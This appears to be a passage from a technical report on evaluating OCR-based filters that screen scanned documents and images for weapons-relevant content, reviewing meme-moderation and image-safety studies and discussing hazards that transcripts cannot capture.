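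Printing 500 documents is manageable, but it can't reproduce faded ink or decades of wear. The developer should add a few hundred real scans on the harmless subject and have people transcribe them. Comparing the filter's scores on each scan's human transcript and OCR output then tests how OCR errors on damaged pages affect filtering.

### The nearest published tests

Neither Chen and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues report an end-to-end figure for their filters for weapons-relevant text, described earlier. The closest evidence comes from content moderation, where harmful words often appear inside pictures.

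#### Hateful memes with correct and OCR text

*Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) reports a test close to the paired one described above. It used 540 memes from a Facebook dataset that supplies each meme's correct text. Several classifiers already trained on memes from that dataset scored them once with the correct text and once with text from Tesseract. The table gives F1 scores.

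| Classifier | What it receives | Correct text | Tesseract text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text BERT | Text | 0.408 | 0.320 |
| Concat BERT | Text and image | 0.321 | 0.278 |
| MMBT-Grid | Text and image | 0.396 | 0.328 |
| Late Fusion | Text and image | 0.499 | 0.471 |
| CLIP with a simple classifier | Image | 0.556 | 0.556 |

OCR errors lowered the text-only classifier's score by 22% and the Late Fusion score by 6%, which suggests that the image can make up for some damaged words. The CLIP classifier performed best, although it received no text. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to its training on about 400 million captioned web images. Earlier experiments on LAION showed that CLIP also responds to printed words, so it may have used some of the text in the pixels.

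The numbers shouldn't be applied to hazard screening. All the scores are low, Tesseract is weak on text printed over photos, and F1 doesn't show how many hateful memes each classifier missed. The words in a meme also mean little without the picture, whereas a page from a laboratory manual is mostly text.

The study also shows why pairing matters. Late Fusion scored only 0.377 on a second set of memes from Pinterest, but those were different images and the researchers had labelled them by search term, so it is unclear how much of the lower score was due to OCR.

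*MOMENTA* (2021) tested models on two sets of harmful memes. A text model was 69% and 73% accurate, compared with 66% and 69% for an image model and 73% and 77% for a model that used both. Text alone therefore worked better than images alone, unlike in Kirk and colleagues' results with CLIP.

#### OCR compared with models that look at the image

The more recent *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) compares VLMs that judge the image directly with OCR followed by a text model. The paper describes a commercial filter for sexual content. An image classifier and an object detector first examine each picture. OCR then extracts any text, and a 7-billion-parameter language model makes the decision from that text and the names of the detected objects.

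The team picked out 44 test images whose safety depended mainly on the words in them. Of these, 25 were unsafe:

| System | Unsafe images caught | Recall | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny, with OCR | 25 | 100% | 0.12 s |
| ShieldGemma 2, a VLM | 21 | 84% | 1.14 s |
| LlavaGuard, a VLM | 14 | 56% | 4.14 s |

The OCR system also raised fewer false alarms than ShieldGemma 2, about 8 compared with 14 on the 19 safe images. However, a sample of 25 is too small for precise conclusions. Even with no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as about 12% (3 ÷ 25). Panchal and colleagues work for the company that sells the filter, and no one outside it has verified the results. The comparison also put *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) at a disadvantage, because its developers had excluded harm that arises from a combination of picture and printed text.

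Across all 1,054 test images, adding OCR and the language model raised accuracy only from 80.3% to 81.4%. Most of the images were safe or unsafe because of what they depicted rather than their text, so the overall figure understates the benefit for images whose safety depended on text. A hazard-screening team should report results separately for images with a lot of text.

This evidence somewhat supports using OCR followed by a text classifier on documents, particularly because most of a written procedure is in its words. It doesn't include a recall figure for weapons-relevant pages.

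### Hazards that OCR can't read

Some pictures explain a procedure without spelling it out. A perfect transcript would still miss three kinds of information:

- **Unlabelled diagrams.** A drawing may show how to connect pieces of glassware without naming any of them.
- **Steps that appear only in pictures.** A series of photos can show someone weighing a salt, dissolving it and adjusting the pH. The only text might be the numbers 1 to 3.
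- **Captions that depend on the picture.** "Stop when it looks like this" gives a useful instruction beside a photo of a clear solution, but a text classifier has no way to know what "this" is.

Meme research suggests that the third problem can be common. *FBHM* (2026) examined 50 hateful memes that a VLM had missed. In 54% of them, covering either the text or the picture corrected the model's answer, so the mistake depended on the combination of the two. Laboratory manuals probably rely on such combinations less than memes, which often use them for a joke.

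These hazards put a ceiling on recall. If text carries the dangerous information in only a share *t* of hazardous images, then:

recall over all hazardous images = t × recall on images with hazardous text

With an invented *t* of 0.90, recall in the first example falls from 68% to about 62%. Even with perfect detection, transcription and classification, recall would be only 90%.

The paired test can't detect this loss because every document in it began as text. To estimate *t*, a developer could take a sample of real images on the harmless subject and ask two specialists whether each one explains a procedure. The specialists would then read only the transcript of each image and decide whether the procedure was still clear. If 200 images explained a procedure and it was still clear in 180 of their transcripts, *t* would be 0.90.

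For the remaining images, a VLM could describe the picture and its caption together, and the hazard classifier could score the description. This would work only if the VLM recognised the equipment and actions, so the VLM needs the same kind of test. The developer can also judge images by the document they appear in. If a manual's text is hazardous, removing all its images also removes the wordless diagrams, but this doesn't catch diagrams posted on their own.
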